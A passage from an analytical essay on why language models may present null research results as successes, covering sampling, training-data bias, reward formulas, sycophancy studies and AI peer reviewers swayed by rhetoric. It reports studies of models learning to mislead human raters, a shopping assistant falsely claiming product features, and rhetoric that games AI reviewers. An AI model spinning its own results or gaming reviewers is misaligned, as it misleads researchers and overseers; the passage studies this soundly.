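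This differs from a shortage of null papers, because a model could be capable of reporting a failure and still not do so in an abstract. The same model might write "no improvement over the baseline, closing this" in a bug report about the same experiment.

### How sampling can strengthen a habit

A model's probabilities do not fully determine how often it produces a given framing. The software that runs the model usually draws each token at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the likely ones. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If we treat the framing as a single choice between positive and plain, a positive framing with probability p appears with probability

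$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}} .$$

Low temperatures exaggerate whichever framing is already more likely. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, a 60% chance of positive framing becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Setting T to 0.5 also raises the 80% from the spin example to 94%, but lowers the 32% from the prior example to 19%. Near zero, a small change in the training text could reverse the output, because a drop from 51% to 49% in the probability of positive framing would take the model from always using it to never using it.

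The framing of a real report depends on many of its hundreds of tokens. Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature token by token is not the same as favouring the most likely complete texts. In an example adapted from theirs, a model gives a probability of 40% to one plain sentence and 30% each to two positive sentences that share a different opening. At a temperature of 0.5, token-by-token sampling picks the positive opening 69% of the time. Applying the same temperature to whole sentences would square their probabilities, giving 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 for the positive sentences and 0.4² = 0.16 for the plain one, so a positive sentence would appear only 53% of the time. At a temperature near zero, token-by-token sampling would always choose a positive sentence, although the plain one is the most likely of the three.

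Ordinary temperature settings can favour a framing because it can be worded in many ways. If authors have more ways to present success than to admit failure, these settings would favour success, but the reverse could hold in other fields. Sampling whole texts from the sharpened distribution is not an easy alternative. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing methods do not do this accurately on realistic computing budgets.

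Post-training may similarly strengthen a model's existing tendencies. Karan and Du review evidence that reinforcement learning works partly by making a base model's likely outputs even more likely. If so, a moderate tendency toward positive framing learned from the literature could become a strong one even when the reward does not favour it. An increase in positive framing after post-training would then not be enough to show that the reward favoured it.

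### Chauhan's null result gap

Chauhan has tried to put a number on the literature's distortion. The null result gap is the share of hypotheses in the literature that the corpus presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate:

$$\Delta = P(\text{presented as successful}) - P(\text{true or replicates}).$$

For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at 92% and the second at 36%, a gap of 0.56. The 36% comes from a project that tried to replicate 100 psychology studies. With the 55% success rate from the more recent replications in the social and behavioural sciences, the gap would be 0.37. Chauhan also estimates gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes the figures for all three fields as orders of magnitude.

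The gap depends on whether claims are true, not on how papers word their results. If a psychologist accurately reports a p-value of 0.03 and the effect later fails to replicate, the paper widens the gap even though it contains no spin. A small study that misses a real effect doesn't widen the gap, even if its author spins the null result as a success, because the hypothesis is true. A model trained on a literature with a large gap might therefore treat too many claims as true and still report its own null results correctly.

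Chauhan's amplification index is the product of assumed factors for search, writing and automated review (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18). Elsewhere Chauhan uses the same name for that product multiplied by the gap (0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22). The 2.18 is a ratio that leaves out the size of the original distortion. The 1.22 looks like an enlarged gap, but a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Chauhan says that the index is not a probability and interprets 1.22 as saturation, meaning that the system has little remaining pressure to represent failures.

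The evidence behind the multipliers is mostly about other problems. The writing factor draws on a study in which language models' summaries of research overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, but a summary can overgeneralise a harmful or null finding as easily as a beneficial one. The review factor draws partly on the tendency of models acting as judges to prefer the first answer they see, which is unrelated to positive results. The search factor draws on Franco and colleagues' finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones, but Chauhan does not derive 1.4 from that difference. The difference also arises at publication, before any search, so the gap in the literature may already include it.

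Chauhan argues that the conclusion holds even with lower factors, since 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 still give an index of 1.52. But the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the index cannot represent a system that reduces the bias, such as an AI research agent that deliberately searches for failed replications. The index usefully lists places where bias could enter, but it does not measure how much bias there is.

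### What each route predicts

The four routes lead to different expectations about when a base model will frame null results positively:

| Route | Where positive framing should be most common | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Spin in published null papers | Fields whose null papers contain the most spin, even when the results are clear | Training text that words null results plainly |
| Too few null papers | Topics with very few null papers | More null papers, even if their share stays the same |
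| Missing or unclear results | Fields with a high share of positive results, when the data are hard to read | A clear statement of the results in the prompt |
| Genre habits | Abstracts and similar formal summaries | Asking for the same results in another type of document |

Balani and Panda's experiment with clear summaries has some bearing on the spin route. None of the 30 neutral responses about a well-powered null result shifted, so the true rate of shifts for that summary is probably below 10%, far less than the share of trial reports with spin. However, the models had been through post-training, which may have removed a habit present in their base models. Because the summary was clear, the experiment also could not reveal errors caused by missing or unclear data.

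Lee suggests comparing medical subfields to see whether models overestimate success most where the published share of positive results is furthest above the true success rate. If they do, that would support the idea that models take their priors from the literature, which would make the unclear-results route more plausible. It would not be evidence for or against the spin route.

An experimenter could test whether positive framing comes from spin or from a shortage of null papers by training two copies of a small model. One would train on the existing literature, and the other on the same literature plus many more null papers in which spin is just as common. The second copy should frame fewer null results positively if the shortage is the cause, and about as many as the first if the model is copying spin.

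## Tests of whether models take over the literature's optimism

Researchers have tested existing models mainly by giving them spun abstracts and by asking them to predict the results of studies. None of these tests compared models trained on literatures with more and less publication bias, so if a model is too optimistic, the cause could be the papers it learned from, its post-training or something about the task.

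### Reading spun abstracts

Yun and colleagues used 30 abstracts of cancer trials, including the breast cancer abstract described earlier. None of the trials had a significant primary outcome, but every abstract overstated the treatment's benefit. Boutron and colleagues had written a neutral version of each abstract, within 25 words of the original length, for an earlier study of how spin affects doctors and cancer researchers. They had also replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A", so readers could not rely on what they already knew.

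Yun and colleagues gave all 60 abstracts to 22 models and asked whether each one contained spin. The models averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 97%, followed by GPT-4o Mini at 85%. Some of the weakest gave the same answer for every abstract. Open models specialised in medicine averaged 63% and general open models 64%, so there is no sign that extra medical training helped them recognise spin.

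The models also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, their ratings were 3.38 points higher for the spun version than for the neutral one, compared with a difference of 0.71 points for the human experts in the earlier study. All 22 models were more affected than the experts, including the models that could identify spin more than 80% of the time.

Some of this difference is reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract do not always report the same results. One trial tested whether adding a new procedure to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, would find more precancerous changes. The spun abstract reports detection rates only for women whose earlier test had been mildly abnormal, 14.4% with the procedure and 11.4% without it. The neutral version gives the rates for all the women, 21.8% and 19.9%, which did not differ significantly.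 GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 after reading the spun version and 3 after reading the neutral one. A reader who saw only the spun version could not have known the overall result, although the focus on a subgroup was a warning sign.

The large differences between the ratings show that the models relied heavily on the wording in front of them, but they don't measure optimism. A model that expected every treatment to work would rate both versions highly, so the difference would be small. This reliance on wording could make an AI research agent's report too positive if the agent takes spun claims from papers it has read. The ratings are weaker evidence about what the agent would write from its own table of results, where there is no spun text to follow.

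Yun and colleagues then asked the 22 models to summarise the abstracts in language a ten-year-old could understand. Three models rated the treatment's benefit from the summaries alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated it 2.47 points higher for summaries of spun abstracts than for summaries of neutral ones. The difference was 3.59 points with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. These differences were close to those for the original abstracts, so the summaries kept the spin but did not clearly add to it. The differences depended more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it. No people rated the summaries, so it is unclear how much they would mislead a patient.

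Summaries can distort a study that contains no spin. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), whose results Chauhan used for the writing factor, examined overgeneralisation, where a summary applies a finding more widely than the study supports. A summary might turn "the drug did not help the patients in this trial" into "the drug does not work". Overgeneralisation would count as positive-result framing only if it affected favourable findings more often than unfavourable ones.

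### Prompts that reduce the effect of spin

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. Telling the models whether an abstract contained spin reduced the difference in rated benefit from 3.38 to 1.94 points. Giving each model its own earlier judgement about spin, which was sometimes wrong, reduced it to 2.59. A single prompt that asked the model to look for spin first and then rate the benefit worked best, reducing the difference to 1.14, still above the experts' 0.71.

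GPT-4o Mini's ratings of the colposcopy trial show why the combined prompt may work better than a label. With the correct label, the model lowered both ratings by a point, to 6 and 2, so the gap between them stayed at four points. With the combined prompt, the ratings were 4 and 2. The model could apparently detect the problem but did not fully adjust its ratings for it until the prompt made that part of the task.

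The prompts were less effective on a second set of 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The difference between the spun and neutral versions was 1.99 points without any changes and 1.05 with correct labels. The models' own labels did not change the difference, probably because the models detected spin only 60% of the time. The combined prompt helped, but less than it had with the cancer trials. The effect of spin was smaller in this set, possibly because GPT-4o left some spin in the neutral versions it wrote. The set also had no human ratings for comparison.

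All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* is more recent, but it tested small open models from the same period on a narrower task. The models judged whether a trial's planned outcome matched its reported one, since a mismatch can reveal that the researchers switched outcomes. A majority vote of three models was right for 90% of the pairs of outcomes, compared with about 79% for answering "different" every time. The study did not test whether switched outcomes changed the models' assessments of a treatment.

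### Predicting the results of studies

Lee proposes a test that uses 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. An experimenter would give several models only what was known at the start of each trial: the hypothesis, drug, disease, phase and design. Each model would then estimate the probability that the trial had succeeded. Lee predicts that the estimates for failed trials will be too high.

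One of the measures Lee proposes, the AUROC, would not detect optimism that raises every forecast equally. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so it measures only how well the forecasts rank the trials. Adding 20 percentage points to every forecast would leave it unchanged. To detect optimism, the experimenter would need to compare the average forecast with the share of trials that succeeded. If the average forecast was 50% and only 30% of the trials succeeded, the forecasts were too optimistic. The trials should also have finished after the model's training data were collected, because otherwise the data might include their results.

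Lee's second proposed experiment adds records of related trials to the prompt. Some prompts would contain only successes, some only failures and some both, with or without an explanation of each failure. Lee expects the prompts with only successes to make the forecasts worse. That result would show that one-sided examples in the prompt can mislead a model, but one-sided papers in its training data might not have the same effect.

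Other researchers have used models to predict results in neuroscience and economics, but their headline figures do not measure optimism. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed models and neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one real and one with its results changed. The models picked the real version 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%. A model's pick was the version to which it gave the higher probability, so this is a fairly direct test of what the models had learned to predict in papers.

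A bias toward positive results could not explain most of the models' success. They did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, without the background and methods, so they must also have been using details of the particular study. If some of the changed abstracts replaced an effect with a null result, though, the bias alone would have been enough to pick the right version of those.

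Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, took 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in economics and asked a GPT model to choose between the real conclusion, its opposite and a third statement, usually some form of "there is no relationship". The model was right 78% of the time. This design lets researchers count how often a model predicts an effect when the study found none. Overall accuracy does not show this, because a model that never chose "no relationship" would lose little accuracy if most published conclusions report an effect.

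### Simulated participants

Models can also be used in place of a study's participants. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments in which people read a scenario and answered questions about it. They treated each model reply as one participant and collected as many replies as each original study had participants. Each prompt described only one experimental condition and did not mention the hypothesis. The researchers then analysed the replies with the original study's methods.

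| Model | Significant main effects reproduced | Significant results where the original main effect was null | Average effect size (about 0.27 in people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 67.8% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.6% | 79.5% | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.2% | 82.8% | 0.63 |

A significant result from GPT-4's simulated participants provides little information about people, because the simulations also produced significant results for most of the effects that were not significant in the human studies (67.8%, as shown in the table). Across all the main effects, 80.6% were significant in the simulations and 73.4% in the human studies. Together, these figures imply that GPT-4 produced significant results for about 85% of the effects that were significant in people. Since 85/68 is 1.25, a significant simulated result raises the odds of a significant human one by only about a quarter.

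The models in these studies answered questions as participants, and an ordinary statistical analysis of their answers found an effect. These results do not show positive-result framing, because the models were not asked to describe any findings. Even if a researcher reports such an effect accurately, it may not exist in people.

The extra effects have several possible causes. Some of the human studies that reported null results may have missed real effects. Simulated participants also vary less than people, which makes small differences easier to detect. For GPT-4, the spread of answers within a condition was 44.8% smaller than in the human data. But the average difference between conditions was 147.3% larger, which the smaller spread cannot explain. Cui and colleagues conclude that these larger differences contributed more to the inflated effects than the smaller spread did.

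Cui and colleagues checked whether the models had been trained on the particular studies they were reproducing. GPT-4 reproduced 75.0% of the significant effects from before 2022 and 68.2% of the later ones. Neither that difference nor the one between open-access and paywalled papers was significant. These checks make it less likely that the models were reproducing memorized results, but the models could still have learned from thousands of other papers that experimental manipulations usually work.

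Post-training probably affected the answers too. GPT-4 reproduced 41.5% of the significant effects in studies involving race, compared with 76.8% in other studies. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model's training to give socially acceptable answers may explain the difference.

The prompts may have created some effects. In 35.3% of the studies, Cui and colleagues adapted the prompt, for example to draw attention to a detail that a model had ignored. Reproduction rates did not differ significantly between studies with adapted and original prompts. However, that comparison covered only effects that were significant in people, so it does not show whether drawing attention to the manipulation produced effects where people had shown none.

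Other simulations have also exaggerated effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes work on 70 preregistered survey experiments in which models' estimates correlated with the human results at about 0.85 but were too large. A model can therefore rank effects well by size while overestimating nearly all of them.

But the errors do not always go in the direction of success. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three models to simulate responses to 11 climate messages that researchers had tested on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average. Two simple regressions, which had the advantage of being fitted to human responses, were off by about 4. For the messages that Li and Ji examined more closely, GPT-4o-mini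 tended to overestimate effects on attitudes but underestimated how much one message changed behaviour, whereas a general expectation of success would have pushed all the estimates up.

Li and Ji found that the models overstated the link between attitudes and behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people but 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people. Such a model could predict a change in behaviour that never happens, and this error could occur even if publication bias did not exist.

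### Forecasts that were too low

The strongest evidence against inherited optimism comes from EDB-Bio, a set of biological hypotheses that Igoe and colleagues used to test Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are much newer than the models in the studies of spin and simulated participants. The hypotheses concern the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. The models saw up to 16 related results before each forecast. In the drug and genetic-variant sets, a hypothesis counted as supported only if the result was statistically significant and in the predicted direction. If the models had learned from the literature to expect positive results, their forecasts should have been too high.

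The models' probability estimates were too low. The models ranked the hypotheses reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.752 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.737 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where chance would give 0.5. But neither model had a significantly better Brier score than a forecaster who said 50% every time.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\theta_i)^2 .$$

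Here p is the forecast for a hypothesis, and θ is 1 if the experiment supported it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.5² = 0.25.

A model can rank hypotheses perfectly and still get a Brier score no better than that of a constant 50% forecast. If it gives every supported hypothesis a probability of 30% and every unsupported one 10%, and there are equal numbers of each, its score is (0.7² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.25. Adding 30 percentage points to every forecast would improve the score to 0.16 without changing the ranking.

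The test had equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses, but the original datasets did not, which may explain part of the models' pessimism. Suppose that only 20% of such hypotheses are normally supported. A model that had learned this rate and used the evidence perfectly would forecast 50% when the correct forecast for the balanced test was 80%. Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from a probability of 50%. This made the forecasts match the actual frequencies somewhat more closely, but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses. Either the models were also too pessimistic for other reasons, or they could not follow the instruction properly.

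Even if the balance explained all the low forecasts, a model that had simply absorbed the 96% success rate of ordinary psychology papers would have been too optimistic on this test.

EDB-Bio does not rule out optimism by models in other situations. A model might learn from large biological datasets that most drugs have no effect on most genes and still learn from machine-learning papers that a newly proposed method nearly always beats its baseline. The two models had also been post-trained, which could have made them more cautious than their base models.

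### What training changed

Igoe and colleagues also tried to correct the forecasts by training an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 32,000 hypotheses from each of the three areas. They called the resulting models Ibis0. Two versions gave their forecasts in words and received a reward of

$$r = 1-(p-\theta)^2 .$$

A third had a new output layer that produced the probability directly.

This reward uses what statisticians call a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster can get the best expected score only by giving the true probability. If a hypothesis has a probability q of being supported, the expected squared error is

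$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2 .$$

The forecast affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. A model therefore gains nothing by exaggerating in either direction.

All three versions of Ibis0 had Brier scores below 0.25 in every area. The version with the new output layer had the best Brier score (0.177) and AUROC (0.820). The two that answered in words were better calibrated, with forecasts that differed from the actual frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average.

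Much of the improvement in calibration came from rescaling the probabilities. Igoe and colleagues got almost as good calibration without training by adjusting the original forecasts with a simple curve fitted to known results. When they trained the third version on two areas and tested it on the remaining one, its calibration carried over, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. They point out that every area had the same 50:50 balance, so the model may have learned only that half the hypotheses were supported. Training can change a model's expectations, but this experiment does not show that it corrected an error learned from the literature.

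The models varied widely in how much they overreacted to new evidence. When Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its forecasts changed about eight times as much as they should have. Training Ibis0 with the reward almost eliminated overreaction in the version that answered without reasoning, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in between. Overreaction could make a report too positive even if the model starts with low expectations, for instance when an agent sees one very good run among several ordinary ones. But it should also make the agent too negative after a very bad run, so it would produce mostly positive reports only if good results were more common or easier to notice.

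In another test, Igoe and colleagues had the models choose which experiment's result to look at first. Despite its better forecasts, Ibis0 did no better than the other models when simply asked to choose. It did better only when a separate procedure used its probabilities to calculate which experiment would reduce the uncertainty most. The experiments chosen this way provided about 2.5 times as much information as those chosen by the best frontier model. If reporting works the same way, a developer could correct a model's expectations and still find that it writes up null results as successes.

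## How rewards could produce the same framing

The reward explanation is that a model frames null results positively because reports of success earn higher scores. The scores can come from a person, a model acting as reviewer, or the task itself.

| Source of the reward | What earns the reward | What the scorer cannot see | Why spin would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Being the better of two answers | Usually the raw data and the abandoned analyses | A success is pleasant to read and agrees with what the user hoped for |
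| Automated reviewers | A finished paper that looks sound and important | The logs and failed runs behind the paper | Confident claims can pass for good science |
| The task itself | A high score on some measure, or delivering what the user requested | How many attempts came before the reported one | A plain null result does not satisfy a request for a finding |

The last column is a hypothesis in each case. Some scorers do favour good news, but others favour accuracy.

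### How a reward adds to what a model learned from papers

Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for drifting away from the model they started with. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard solution to this problem. The new probability of a response y is proportional to its old probability times an exponential function of its reward:

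$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} .$$

(A larger β means a heavier penalty here. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse.)

Suppose that every report on a null result is either positive or plain, and that all reports of the same kind earn the same reward. Dividing the new probability of a positive report by that of a plain one removes the constant of proportionality. Taking logarithms then gives

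$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{r_{\text{pos}}-r_{\text{plain}}}{\beta} ,$$

where p₀ is the starting model's probability of positive framing and p is the trained model's. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, and the last term is the tilt that the reward adds. What the model learned from the literature and what the reward taught it therefore add up.

If a model starts with a 60% chance of positive framing, its odds are 1.5 and its log-odds are 0.41. A tilt of 2 raises the log-odds to 2.41, or odds of 11.1 and a probability of about 92%. A tilt of −2, from a reward that favours plain reports, would lower the probability from 60% to 17%.

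| Starting chance of positive framing | After a tilt of −2 | After a tilt of +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 45% |
| 60% | 17% | 92% |
| 90% | 55% | 98.5% |

A model that frames about half of its null results positively could have started at 10% and been trained with a reward that favoured positive framing, or started at 90% and been trained with one that discouraged it. The finished model's reports are not enough to tell which happened.

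Lowering the sampling temperature only makes the more likely framing even more likely, but a reward can make the less likely framing the usual one. For example, a tilt of 2, which multiplies a framing's odds by e² (about 7.4), raises its probability from 40% to 83%.

A reward can also take effect without any training if a developer has the model write several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this has a similar effect. Suppose each draft has a 60% chance of positive framing, and every positive draft outscores every plain one. With four drafts, the final report would be positive 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97).

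The formula describes training that finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty. Real training only approximates that balance, and the reward is usually an estimate.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a researcher writes "we expect the new method to win", a plain report of a null result would contradict the researcher's stated belief.

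Human preferences are part of the explanation. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data collected by Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

Developers usually fit a reward model to a sample of human comparisons and use it to score outputs during training, rather than having people rate every output. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed had a higher average score.

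On the other prompts, the reward models generally scored correction above agreement. When Shapira and colleagues chose the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on those where correction did. A reward learned from people can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

Even raters who usually prefer good news can produce a reward that discourages it. Suppose the spin is obvious in 15% of spun reports and raters miss it in the rest. They prefer a spun report to a plain one 60% of the time when they miss the spin, but only 1% of the time when they notice it. They would then choose the spun report in 51% of all comparisons. But reward models usually use log-odds, which here average 0.85 × 0.41 − 0.15 × 4.60, or about −0.34. The reward model would score spun reports lower than plain ones on average.

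The drift penalty, β, determines whether training then reduces spin. When reports of the same kind earn different rewards, the tilt is the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' average e^{r/β}. In this example, the share of positive reports would fall from 60% to 59.5% with β = 10, but would rise to 66% with β = 1 because training would favour the spun reports that raters miss.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. They do not test this. If they are right, it would be especially risky to base rewards on a research team's ratings of write-ups of its own experiments.

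### Pleasing users and persuading raters

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested something close to reporting a bad result. A model acted as a shopping assistant and had product information that the user could not see. In different cases, the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about that feature. Liang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8b before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

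| What the assistant knew | Said the feature was present, before training | After training | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | +2.8 |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | +3.0 |

The tilt of 2 in the earlier example is therefore smaller than the changes in this experiment. The two changes are also similar, so most of the final difference between the rows comes from where the model started. Liang and colleagues found that the model's internal estimates of the truth had not deteriorated as much as its statements. The model still had much of the information but had become less likely to report it, as also happens when a model spins a null result it has read correctly.

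A shopping assistant may be an extreme case, because good news about a product satisfies a customer immediately. A scientist might be less pleased by a false success, especially one that a colleague could expose. The experiment also used a model that is small by current standards, so it shows that a reward can have this effect but not how large the effect is in today's research agents.

An earlier study seemed to show the same thing for ordinary human feedback. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer. With a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, training raised people's approval of the answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved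 their accuracy. With a reward model built for this task, people accepted wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0% before training. The trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's code. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the story text, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it against the story.

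Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they went back to the cut stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but does not fully explain why the original model became misleading. They repeated only this version of the experiment and did not rerun the human study.

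Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited information by design, because human evaluators often lack information too. This is a poor way to train a model to answer questions about stories, but many research reports are rated with similarly limited information. Someone who rates a report from its abstract, without seeing the data, is in much the same position as a reward model that scores answers without seeing the story.

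Most studies of sycophancy do not examine spin. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 dealt with models openly giving in to a user's factual error. Only 16 dealt with models subtly favouring a user's view through framing, hedging, selective evidence or omission, which is closest to positive-result framing. Rankings also vary widely between tests, with one benchmark ranking Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered and another ranking it the least. A model that passes a test of factual agreement could still spin its results.

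### Automated reviewers and null results

An automated reviewer can give a paper a lower score because its result is null. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether a paper clearly outperforms relevant baselines. It also notes that papers without substantial improvements are often considered too insignificant to publish. These items describe how human reviewers behave, so the reward from a reviewer model that follows them reflects human publication preferences, even if the model's training text was balanced.

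A model trained with a reviewer that selects for better results could increase its reward by searching for a better result, spinning the one it has, or improving the method. The reviewer favours spin in particular only if wording can make a null result look like an improvement.

*ReviewerGPT?* (2023) gave a language model pairs of short abstracts and asked which abstract in each pair was better. Both abstracts in one pair described the same experiment on coffee and walking speed, with a p-value of 0.35. One correctly said that the test had failed to reject the null hypothesis, and the other wrongly said that the test had accepted it. The model chose the correct abstract, but it failed on a pair designed to detect a bias toward positive results. One pair is very little evidence, and the model is more than three years old.

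### Automated reviewers and cautious wording

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on wording. They told GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, while keeping the scientific content. For example, one version might stress the comparisons that favoured the paper, while its counterpart played them down. Five AI reviewers then rated all the versions.

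| What the rewrite changed | Score change, bolder version | Score change, more restrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |

The share of reviews with a rating of at least 6, which marks an acceptable paper, was 13 percentage points higher for papers that emphasised their evidence than for those that played it down. The difference was 12 points for claims of novelty and 9 for claims of breadth. For novelty and breadth, restrained wording lowered ratings more than bold wording raised them.

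These differences could matter a lot in training. Emphasising the evidence instead of playing it down raised the rating by about 0.59 points in total. If a developer used the raw rating as the reward and set β to 0.3, the log-odds of emphasising the evidence would rise by about 2. A model that did so 60% of the time before training would then do so about 92% of the time. With β = 3, the rate would rise only to about 65%.

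Li and colleagues also tried a strict prompt that told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered the average rating by 1.36 points, but the difference in ratings between strong and weak emphasis on evidence was 0.72 points, compared with 0.46 under the standard prompt. Making reviewers harsher may therefore not make them less susceptible to presentation.

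The effect of rewriting a paper depended on which model reviewed it and which model rewrote it. Averaged over six kinds of rewriting, the restrained versions lowered a paper's score by 0.29 to 0.37 points when Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed it and changed the score by less than 0.07 points when GPT-5.5 did. Making a paper bolder in all six ways at once raised its score by 0.38 points when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did.

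These were ordinary papers, and the rewriting models had instructions to keep bold claims within the evidence. The experiment shows that AI reviewers can penalise careful wording, but it does not measure how they would score a spun null result. The automatic checks covered citations, equations, code and similar elements, so some rewrites may also have changed the meaning of the text.

### Candid limitations

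Authors who admit a weakness may be giving reviewers a criticism to use. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that AI reviews matched the limitations authors had disclosed much more closely than human reviews did. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) notes that models often repeat the limitations that authors state, and that researchers may leave out major weaknesses for fear of rejection.

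A model may mention an article's limitations without giving it a low score. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) looked at articles that people had rated poorly and models had not. In several cases, both the human and AI reviews mentioned limits in the work's methods or importance, but the AI review had a more positive tone.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave lower scores to human-written papers with more negative keywords in their abstracts, but higher scores to model-written papers with more of these keywords. The keywords partly reflect a paper's topic, such as bias or fairness, so neither pattern isolates the effect of admitting a weakness. Still, the result for model-written papers is hard to reconcile with a general rule that AI reviewers mark papers down for bad news.

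### Claims that reviewers fail to check

Spin raises the reward most when the reviewer does not compare the claims with the results. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) altered papers to make their parts inconsistent with each other. One alteration changed the finding that a system beat certain baselines into a claim that it beat all existing models. Another changed a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. The researchers compared reviews of the original and altered papers and found that automatic reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning.

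Newer AI reviewers can catch some errors very well. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark that uses real papers from astrophysics and machine learning, GPT-5.5 detected a larger share of numerical errors as their severity increased, from 42% to 100% in astrophysics and from 47% to 100% in machine learning. Tools did not reliably help. They helped Claude Opus 4.7 detect more numerical and mathematical errors in astrophysics when it followed a structured prompt, but with a free-form prompt it found fewer errors with tools than without them.

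The spun sentence about the image-sorting method would be harder to catch, because it contains no wrong number.

An author can also argue with a reviewer. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that an AI referee's average rating rose by 0.53 points after it received confident rebuttals to its criticisms that contained no new evidence. If a research agent were rewarded after such an exchange, insisting that it had succeeded could earn as much reward as running a missing control, with less work.

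### Tasks that ask for a finding

A request for good news, such as Balani and Panda's instruction to search for positive signals, changes the starting log-odds in the formula. A later reward for satisfying users would add to that change.

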